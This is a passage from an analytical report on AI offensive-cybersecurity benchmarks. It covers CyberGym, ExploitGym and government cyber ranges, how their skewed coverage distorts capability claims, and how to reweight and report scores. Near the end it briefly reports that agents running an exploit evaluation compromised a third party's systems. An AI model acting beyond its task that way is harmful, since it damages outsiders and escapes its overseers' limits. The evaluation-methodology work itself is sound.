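A benchmark built from recent CVEs misses old flaws, but adding them could make its results harder to interpret. Many old flaws have public exploits, which a model may have seen during training. The test would still be realistic, because attackers can use the same exploits, but success would be weaker evidence that the agent can develop an attack itself.

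### What the lists miss

A CVE list includes only flaws that somebody has found and published, so it leaves out most flaws in private web applications. The number of CVEs also depends on who can issue identifiers. Zero Day Clock, a site that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, never divides the number of exploited flaws by the number published, partly because the CVE Program has allowed more organisations to issue identifiers. A falling share of exploited CVEs might only mean that people are reporting more flaws.

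The labels are also incomplete. The organisation that published the CVE supplied a weakness type for 67% of the records in MITRE's latest dataset, up from 53% a year earlier. CISA and the US vulnerability database supplied some of the missing labels. Some CWE categories also contain others, so a heap overflow may be labelled as an out-of-bounds write, which is broader, as MITRE notes. Both categories are in the top ten for exploited CVEs, so their separate ranks are less certain than the conclusion that attackers use memory bugs.

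CISA's KEV catalogue is far from complete. GCVE found 3,135 exploited vulnerabilities across five catalogues, and KEV contained 1,726 of them, or 55%. The other catalogues draw on different evidence. The Shadowserver Foundation, for example, runs honeypots, which are decoy machines that record attacks. Across all five catalogues, 58% of the vulnerabilities are supported only by reports, and only 32% by both reports and direct observations. Merging the catalogues would cover more vulnerabilities but make the standard of proof less uniform.

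Cross-site request forgery and abuse of permissions could also rank low among exploited CVEs partly because they are hard to detect. MITRE warns that both may be underreported. Part of a cross-site request forgery attack takes place outside the victim organisation's network, where its monitoring may miss it, and abuse of permissions can look like normal use of an application. This weakens the case for removing permission flaws from a suite just because they are missing from the top ten.

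Google's count leaves out every flaw that attackers first exploited after the patch came out. Such attacks are common. In one case, a group was exploiting a BeyondTrust flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week. Greig quotes Google's researchers as saying that attackers may be using AI to compare patched and unpatched software and quickly build exploits.

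In the first eight months of 2026, Google recorded 141 vulnerabilities that had been both disclosed and exploited, compared with 127 in all of 2025. This count is broader than the count of 90 zero-days. About 14% of the 2026 flaws affected security appliances and network edge devices, similar to the 16% of 2025 zero-days that affected edge devices.

Zero-day counts also depend on what defenders can detect. Most edge devices don't run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers, so Charrier and colleagues think the 14 zero-days they found in such devices are an undercount. Browser zero-days fell to less than 10% of the total, which they attribute partly to better browser defences and partly to attackers hiding their work better. The share of exploited zero-days that affect edge devices and browsers is therefore uncertain, and benchmarks seldom include either.

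The phone figure may be too high for a different reason. Several attacks in 2025 combined three or more flaws to take over a phone, and each flaw counts separately. The count of phone flaws rose from 9 to 15 in a year, but the number of complete attacks may have risen less.

None of the lists gives more weight to a flaw used against a million people than to one used against ten. Honeypot data can show how often attackers try a flaw, but honeypots imitate servers and devices that anyone can reach over the internet, so they would record few attacks on phones or browsers. Of the seven flaws that Zero Day Clock labels in its chart for the first week of September 2026, five are in Citrix or Fortinet network products.

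### Recalculating a score

Once a reader has chosen a population, the weighted score is

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

*w* is a target type's share of the reference population, and *p* is the agent's success rate on that type. The shares must add up to 1. If they match the suite's own shares, S equals the published score.

ExploitGym makes a good example because Wang and colleagues publish success rates by target. Userspace, V8 and Linux kernel tasks make up 57.9%, 20.6% and 21.5% of the suite, so Claude Mythos Preview's rates with standard defences off give a score of

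0.579 × 20.6% + 0.206 × 20.5% + 0.215 × 6.2% = 17.5%.

The same calculation gives GPT-5.5 a score of 13.4%. Mythos Preview leads mainly because most of the tasks are in userspace, where it did better. GPT-5.5 had the higher rate on kernels, at 11.4%, so its position improves as the share of kernels grows. For a population of only userspace programs and kernels, the scores would be:

| Share of kernels | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
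|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.6% | 13.7% |
| 25% | 17.0% | 13.1% |
| 50% | 13.4% | 12.5% |
| 75% | 9.8% | 12.0% |
| 100% | 6.2% | 11.4% |

The order changes at the point where Mythos Preview's advantage in userspace exactly balances GPT-5.5's advantage on kernels. Mythos Preview is 6.9 percentage points ahead in userspace and 5.2 behind on kernels, so the share of kernels at that point is

6.9 ÷ (6.9 + 5.2) = 57%.

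Both models would then score about 12.4%. Neither model's performance would have changed, but a reader interested mostly in kernels would now choose GPT-5.5.

The 57% is an estimate, and the kernel results behind it rest on only 12 and 22 successes. If the two models' results were independent, GPT-5.5's advantage on kernels would have a margin of error of about 5.6 points either way. The order would change once kernels exceeded about 39% of the population if the advantage were at the top of that range, and would never change if it were at the bottom. Using the results with standard defences on, the order would change at about 53%, but that figure rests on even fewer successes.

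The KEV catalogue provides real weights for ExploitGym's other pair of targets, V8 and the Linux kernel. It has 40 entries for V8 and 32 for the kernel, which gives weights of 56% and 44%. With these weights, Mythos Preview scores 14.2% and GPT-5.5 scores 13.2%. This reduces Mythos Preview's lead from about four points to one, which is too small to decide between the models.

### Target types with no tasks

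The formula needs a success rate for every target type. A suite with no phone tasks provides no success rate for phones, so increasing the weight on phones can't make up for the missing tasks.

Dropping the missing types and rescaling the other weights to add up to 1 assumes that the agent would do as well on the missing types as it does, on average, on the tested ones. Treating the missing rate as zero assumes that it would always fail on them, which would make an untested agent look harmless.

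It is safer to calculate the lowest and highest rates that the evidence allows. Suppose a suite covers a share *c* of the population, and the agent's success rate on that part is *p*. If the agent would fail on everything else, its overall rate is *cp*. If it would always succeed on everything else, the remaining share, 1 − *c*, is added in full. So

cp ≤ overall success rate ≤ cp + (1 − c).

In a hypothetical case, a suite covers 40% of the population and an agent solves 90% of its tasks. The agent's success rate across the whole population is then between 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% and 36% + 60% = 96%. Rescaling the weights would give 90%, close to the top of that range, without any evidence from the other 60%.

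The range is always 1 − *c* wide, here 60 points, however well the agent does. Even a perfect score on the covered part would leave a range of 40% to 100%. A harder test of the same targets could compare strong agents more accurately, but only tests of the missing targets, or other evidence about them, can narrow the range.

The limits also affect comparisons between agents. If a second agent solved half of the tasks in the invented suite, its overall rate would lie between 20% and 80%. The first agent would be better on the covered targets, but the second could be better overall if it did much better on the rest.

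Actual coverage can be much lower than 40%. V8 and the Linux kernel together make up about 4% of the KEV catalogue. If only the results on those two were relevant, Mythos Preview's 14.2% on that mix would mean that its success rate on the whole catalogue could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 97%. ExploitGym's userspace tasks would cover some more of the catalogue, but even 10% coverage would leave a range of 90 percentage points.

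Such wide limits may seem useless, but they show how much of any single overall figure comes from assumptions. A reader with some evidence about the missing targets can narrow them openly. In the invented case, suppose that other tests suggest a rate of 10% to 50% on the missing targets. The overall rate would then lie between

36% + 0.6 × 10% = 42% and 36% + 0.6 × 50% = 66%.

The narrower range is only as reliable as the evidence for the 10% and 50% figures. Results from tests with a different goal, such as crashing a program instead of taking control of it, would not be enough to justify those figures.

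### Tasks that don't represent their type

Reweighting can correct for how many kernel tasks a suite has, but not for which kernel bugs it includes. Some of ExploitGym's kernel bugs may be impossible to exploit, while attackers have successfully exploited every kernel flaw in the KEV catalogue. An agent could therefore exploit a much larger share of the catalogue's kernel flaws than of ExploitGym's.

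Suppose half of a suite's kernel flaws are exploitable, and an agent solves 20% of those and none of the others. Its kernel rate on the suite would be 10%, but its rate on a population containing only exploitable kernel flaws would be 20%. Changing the weight given to kernels wouldn't correct this, because the calculation would still use the 10% rate.

A reader could divide kernel flaws into finer types, such as those with a known exploit and those without. This helps if the suite's makers publish results for each type and each type still has enough tasks. Splitting by source, part of the kernel and kind of bug would reduce the bias but increase the random error, because each group would soon have only a few tasks and some would have none.

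Differences in defences are harder to correct for. ExploitGym's main rates come from tests with standard defences off, while attackers usually have to deal with some of them. In Google's browser cases, every sandbox escape that Charrier and colleagues identified in 2025 used a flaw in the operating system or the device's hardware components. The V8 tasks don't include that step, so no weighting can make them represent a complete browser attack.

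### Several tasks from one project

Tasks from one project share code, build files and input formats, so an agent may tend to pass or fail them together. Simple margins of error, however, are calculated as if tasks were independent.

Survey statisticians have a formula for the same problem, which arises when they interview several people from one household. If *n* is the number of tasks, *m* is the typical number per project and *r* is the correlation between results within a project, then

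effective number of tasks = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r).

Every task counts in full when *r* is 0, but when *r* is 1, all the tasks from a project have the same result and together provide only as much evidence as one task.

For an uneven suite, *m* should be the number of tasks divided by the effective number of projects, which gives more weight to large projects. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks and about 46 effective projects, so its *m* is about 33, compared with a simple average of eight. Nobody has published CyberGym's *r*, but even an *r* of 0.1 would make the 1,507 tasks equivalent to about 360 independent ones. The margin of error for a 20% success rate would then double from about 2 percentage points to 4.

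ExploitGym's 520 userspace tasks come from 161 projects. If the tasks were spread evenly across those projects, the same correlation would make them equivalent to about 425 independent tasks. The spread is probably uneven, because most of the tasks come from CyberGym's collection, so the reduction is likely to be larger.

Reweighting can make this problem worse by giving a large weight to a type that has few projects. ExploitGym's browser set is the extreme case, because all 185 tasks come from V8. They can give a fairly precise success rate for V8 bugs like those in the suite, but they cover only one JavaScript engine. Adding more V8 tasks would not show how much success rates vary between V8 and the engines in Firefox or Safari.

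## Judging claims about overall offensive capability

People usually quote a benchmark score to support a broader claim. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a launch announcement, describes Mythos 5 as having "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world". No suite covers enough kinds of software to establish that. The common claims need different evidence, and skew affects some more than others:

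| Claim | Evidence it needs | How a skewed suite can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A model can carry out a kind of attack | One genuine success | People stretch the result to targets outside the suite |
| A model cannot carry out a kind of attack | Many serious attempts on that target, all failed | The suite may have no such tasks |
| Model A is more dangerous than model B | Results on the targets that matter, and who can use each model | Another mix of targets can reverse the order |
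| Capability is rising at a given rate | Tests that stay hard enough throughout | Scores stall when the suite runs out of hard tasks |
| A model has or has not crossed a risk threshold | Evidence on each condition in the threshold | Thresholds often concern well-defended systems, which few suites include |

### Why a failure proves less than a success

An agent that breaks into a program through a memory bug has shown that it can do so, even if the suite lacks phone or firmware tasks. But the success has to be genuine, and the agent may have used a different flaw from the one assigned or remembered a published exploit. The claim also must not go beyond what the agent did. For example, exploiting a JavaScript engine with the sandbox off does not show that an agent can take over a browser.

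A failure has more possible causes, such as a short time limit, poor tools or a safety filter. Even in a sound test, failures only put an upper limit on the success rate. If an agent fails all of *n* independent attempts, the highest rate that fits the result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a system fails all ten attempts at one type of target, its true success rate on that type could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If it fails all of 100 attempts, the upper limit falls to 3%. When a suite omits a target type, there are no attempts to count, so its results can't rule out any success rate on that type.

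One negative result on Claude Mythos Preview was out of date within about two months. In its April 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that an early version had failed outside testers' simulation of an industrial control system. In June, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower, the institute's industrial simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts. This was probably the same test, because the April card doesn't name the testers but describes their simulations in almost the same words as the institute later used. According to Epoch AI, the version Anthropic released to its partners in April was much stronger than the early one.

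The newer Mythos 5 then failed to complete Cooling Tower. According to the findings Anthropic published, the institute drew "no strong conclusion" from this about the model's ability to attack industrial systems. That was sensible, since an older model from the same family had already completed it.

Safety filters can also produce low scores. In Vals AI's *CyberBench*, models must trigger and repair bugs from OSS-Fuzz, and a refusal counts as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.36% with ordinary access and 74.58% under Anthropic's programme for vetted security users. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.07% and ranked 45th out of 48 entries, although OpenAI considers that Astra meets its most serious threshold for cybersecurity capability. Refusals most likely explain the low score. It helps estimate what an ordinary user can get from Astra, but not what the model could do without its safeguards.

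### CyberGym from 17.9% to 97%

CyberGym's scores rose from under 20% to near the maximum in little more than a year:

| Date | Model or system | Score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, the best single model at launch | 17.9% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% |
| 8 August 2026 | The leader at that time | 93.2% |
| Late August 2026 | TrendAI's AESIR | 97% |
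| November 2026 | China Mobile's TieYing | 96.35% |

The launch figure comes from *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst. It fits the roughly 20% that Wang and colleagues report for the best combinations of model and agent software. Anthropic's system cards confirm both Mythos scores. The August figures come from a TrendAI press release (LiveNews.co.nz's *TrendAI™ Ranks First on CyberGym Agentic AI Security Benchmark*, 2026), and the latest from ChinaTechNews' *How Did China Mobile's AI Agent Score on a Brutal Global Cybersecurity* (2026).

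The top two scores come from systems rather than single models. AESIR combines seven models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI, and TieYing uses several cooperating agents. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* reports 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's model for authorised security work, and calls it the highest single-model score reported at the time. Some of the rise from 17.9% to 97% therefore comes from better systems around the models.

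CyberGym is now saturated, even though the top score is still below 100%. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's bug descriptions were too vague and treated 95% as the highest meaningful score. Two systems have since passed 95%, which is possible because an agent with a vague description can still hit the intended bug, perhaps by trying many inputs. According to depthfirst, other failures come from the grader or from descriptions that don't match the fix, and the difference between 90% and 95% may mostly reflect tuning to the benchmark.

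In Anthropic's results, the strongest models could almost always cause a crash, but they sometimes failed to reproduce the described bug. Mythos 5 failed 16.2% of the tasks, though only 0.6% of all tasks ended without a crash. So in about 96% of its failures, it crashed the program without reproducing that bug.

CyberGym is saturated only as a measure of how well agents reproduce known memory bugs. The rise to 97% adds no evidence about how well they handle permission flaws in PHP applications or bugs in router firmware, because the suite has never included such tasks.

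Even for memory bugs, similar CyberGym scores can conceal large differences in skill. Anthropic ran three models on CyberGym and on two harder tests of its own. In the OSS-Fuzz test, the model has to find a flaw in a fully patched program without any clues and get as far as it can in exploiting it. The Firefox test requires a complete exploit:

| Model | CyberGym | OSS-Fuzz test, any crash | OSS-Fuzz test, took control of the program | Firefox test |
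|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1% | 61.5% | No targets | 8.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% | 76.7% | 12 targets | 70.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 80.0% | 13 targets | 88.4% |

Opus 4.8 scores less than six points below Mythos 5 on CyberGym but produced a tenth as many Firefox exploits. The crash rate in the OSS-Fuzz test has since levelled off too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives similar crash rates for Claude Opus 5 (79.4%) and Mythos 5.1 (78.7%), but Opus 5 took control of 4 targets while Mythos 5.1 took control of 17.

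### What developers test instead

Anthropic dropped CyberGym and tested Mythos 5.1 on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and its own OSS-Fuzz and Firefox tests. These are harder, which deals with the saturation, and they add browser engines and the Linux kernel. But most of the skew remains, because almost all the targets are still written in C or C++, the bugs are still mainly memory bugs, and there are no tests on web applications.

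OpenAI does test web applications. Epoch AI reports that the company runs 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 tasks, without giving the model the source code or a description of the flaw. PHP makes up between 53% and 71% of those 34 tasks, depending on which six OpenAI left out. OpenAI also uses 15 private cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to link several attacks.

Epoch AI lists a score of 0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on CyScenarioBench, a private test made by the security company Irregular, compared with 36.7% for Mythos 5. The test counts only fully completed attacks, so an agent that got through most of an attack would score zero, the same as one that achieved nothing.

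The UK AI Security Institute uses its own tasks and cyber ranges, and keeps its conclusions close to what they test. It judged Mythos 5 capable of attacking "small enterprise networks with weak security" once the model already has access. The institute thus specifies the target's size, its defences and the attacker's starting point. It bases this judgement mainly on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that Mythos 5 took over completely in 6 of 10 attempts.

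A second network, Doing Life, has antivirus software on every machine and a few other basic defences. No model had completed all 23 steps by June, though Mythos 5 often reached step 21. The institute also points out that both networks are small and that nobody responds when an attack sets off an alarm. The conclusion might therefore not cover larger networks or those where someone responds to alarms.

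### Mythos Preview on Firefox and operating systems

Anthropic built its Firefox test with Mozilla, using flaws that Mozilla had since fixed. The model received 50 groups of crashes and made five attempts per group, 250 in all. It had to choose a promising bug and turn it into an exploit that could read and copy a secret. The target was Firefox's JavaScript engine, running without the browser's sandbox and some of its other defences.

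Mythos Preview succeeded in 70.8% of the attempts, but almost every success used the same two bugs, whichever crashes it started from. When Anthropic removed those two bugs and reran the test, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. In all, it used four different bugs to run its own code, while Claude Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

The 70.8% measures how reliably Mythos Preview finds and uses the best bug available, not the share of Firefox bugs it can exploit. That is a realistic skill, since an attacker would also choose the easiest route. But the 250 attempts provide little evidence about other Firefox bugs, and the same is true of Mythos 5.1's later score of 98.0%. The exploits that Mythos Preview built from 8 of 18 Firefox patches are a better guide to the share of bugs it can exploit.

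Anthropic has also reported attacks on operating systems, which Jang and colleagues summarise. Mythos Preview ran code remotely on FreeBSD, a Unix-like system, through its network file-sharing service. On Linux, it combined several steps to raise an ordinary user's privileges despite randomised kernel addresses. Together with its Windows kernel exploits, these attacks are good evidence that the model can attack all three systems, but they don't show how often it succeeds. When the outside testers tried the early version in April, it found no new way out of a properly configured, fully updated sandbox.

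### Which model is more dangerous

GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, a difference of 1.8 points. If the results were independent, the margin of error on that difference would be about 2.6 points, even before allowing for tasks that come from the same project. The difference is too small to rank the two models on CyberGym, let alone on overall offensive capability.

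Scores from different developers are even harder to compare. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity* quotes a table in which OpenAI reports ExploitBench scores of 74.2% for Mythos Preview and 73.5% for its own GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's June card reports 69% for Mythos Preview, which would put it behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies may have used different set-ups or scoring rules.

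Changing the target can matter much more. On CyberBench, which consists mostly of memory bugs in compiled programs, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 75.48% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 73.69%. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* reports results on 100 private web targets, which agents attack without seeing the source code. DeepSeek's model solved 21 of them and Haiku solved none. The CyberBench scores alone would not have predicted this gap, though refusals may account for some of Haiku's zero.

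Whether one model is more dangerous than another also depends on access. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Anthropic offers Fable to the public with filters that block most offensive work, and it limits Mythos to vetted users. A weaker model without filters could help more attackers than a stronger one that few people can use.

### How fast capability is rising

CyberGym's best single-model score rose by 65 points between June 2025 and April 2026, or about 6.5 points a month. It then rose by 0.7 points in the two months between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. The same two models were 17.6 points apart on the Firefox test, so the small CyberGym gain doesn't by itself show that progress had almost stopped.

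Corrections to old scores can be larger than the improvement from one model to the next. Anthropic's April card gives Claude Opus 4.6 a CyberGym score of 67%, but Epoch AI uses 74%, following a note in a later Anthropic card. That seven-point revision is ten times the gap between the two Mythos models.

Combining many tests reduces these problems. Epoch AI merged about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and adjusted some scores for tasks that may be impossible. For example, ExploitGym's makers estimated that only 60–70% of its bugs let an attacker run code. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym in November, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym*. That could be about three-quarters of the highest achievable score.

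On Epoch AI's index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Because the index combines several benchmarks, this is better evidence of a jump than a result from any single one. But much of the jump came from a few tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. None of the index's benchmarks is devoted to phones or device firmware, so the trend describes progress on the kinds of attack that people have built tests for.

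### Whether a model has crossed a threshold

Anthropic and OpenAI both published threshold decisions on 1 September 2026, for different models. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, the lower of its two risk tiers, which covers models that still need people to complete large operations. A Tier 2 model must run operations entirely by itself, develop new offensive capabilities and adapt to stay inside a network. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI decided that Astra met the company's Critical threshold. A model can meet that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help.

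The definitions differ, so the decisions alone can't show that Astra is the more capable model. Neither definition includes a benchmark score. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's risk assessments under its main safety policy come down to overall impressions, and asks which number would have triggered the next biology threshold. The same question applies to the cyber tiers, whose published wording gives no such number.

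OpenAI's decision doesn't depend on a public suite. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers, so it built a replacement from 20 more recent flaws in the same JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer, and on the operating system it went from an ordinary user account to full control.

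These results are strong evidence that Astra can attack well-defended software. But the word "many" in the threshold implies more breadth than one browser and one operating system, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe other targets in detail. A cautious company may still be right to act before it has tested every such target. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), allowed for incomplete evidence by saying only that the company could not rule out critical capabilities.

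Skewed test coverage is more of a problem for the claim that a model has not crossed a threshold, because that claim relies on not having seen something. Anthropic wrote that it had "yet to see novel offensive capability" from Mythos 5.1. Three of the four capability tests in the model's card start from a known flaw, and none requires the model to stay hidden in a network, so the tests would be unlikely to reveal the abilities that define Tier 2. The decision that the model has not crossed the threshold must therefore rest largely on other evidence or on judgement.

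### One way in may be enough

An attacker needs only one way in, so a high score on web applications or libraries may be alarming enough, whatever else a suite leaves out. Low success rates can also add up. If an agent has a chance *p* of breaking into each target and tries *k* independent targets, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tries 50 targets has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are less independent, because organisations often run the same software and install the same fixes. Even so, a company's least protected system matters more than its average one, and it could easily be an old WordPress plugin.

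This is a good reason to treat a high score on a skewed suite as a warning, but the score doesn't measure how many organisations an agent could break into or what it could do once inside. The Last Ones gives the agent access at the start, which a flaw in a public web application could provide in a real attack. The two stages were tested separately, and an agent could fail at either. Claude Opus 5, the leading model on BB Arena's web targets, solved 22 of 100, although the top five there included no Mythos or Astra model.

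### A crash is far from a compromise

People who think the scores exaggerate the danger can point out that crashing a test program falls far short of compromising a defended product. In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, Mythos 5 crashed 80% of about 830 targets but took control of only 13 (1.6%). Agents on KEX-bench also often crashed a kernel without gaining the required control. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl, one of the most heavily checked open-source projects, and reported four others that were false.

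The objection is correct about CyberGym, where a task requires only a crash, but it is much weaker as a claim about the best current models. Astra's browser attack included the sandbox escape that the JavaScript-engine suites leave out. OpenAI also describes an incident in which agents running the ExploitGym evaluation compromised the systems of a third party, the AI company Hugging Face, so agents have gone beyond test programs at least once. How often they could do the same to a company with alert defenders has not been measured.

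### How to report a score

A score is much harder to misread if its scope comes with it. CyberBench is a good example. Vals AI explains that most of its tasks involve memory errors and similar faults in compiled code, and it names web security and network intrusion among the areas it doesn't cover. A full report needs five parts, shown here for Mythos 5's 83.8% on CyberGym:

1. **Composition.** Count the tasks and projects by language, bug class and target type. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks from 188 open-source projects, with 1,504 in C or C++. Nearly all are memory bugs in userspace programs.
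2. **Filters.** List the rules that decided which flaws got in. A fuzzer had to find each bug, one input had to trigger it reliably, and the developers' note on the fix had to describe it.
3. **Results by type.** Give successes and attempts for each type, along with the model version, tools, safeguards and information supplied. Mythos 5 had one attempt per task, with safeguards off and a description of each bug. Anthropic published no breakdown by bug class.
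4. **Untested types.** Name the important targets with no tasks, and don't fill them in with the average. For CyberGym, these include web applications, kernels, browsers, phones, firmware and closed-source products.
5. **A matching claim.** Use the same limits in the conclusion as in the evidence.

The claim for Claude Mythos 5 would be that, given the source code and a short description of each bug, it reproduced 83.8% of 1,507 known bugs in open-source userspace programs, nearly all of them memory bugs in C or C++. The claim would also state that the test did not require a working exploit.
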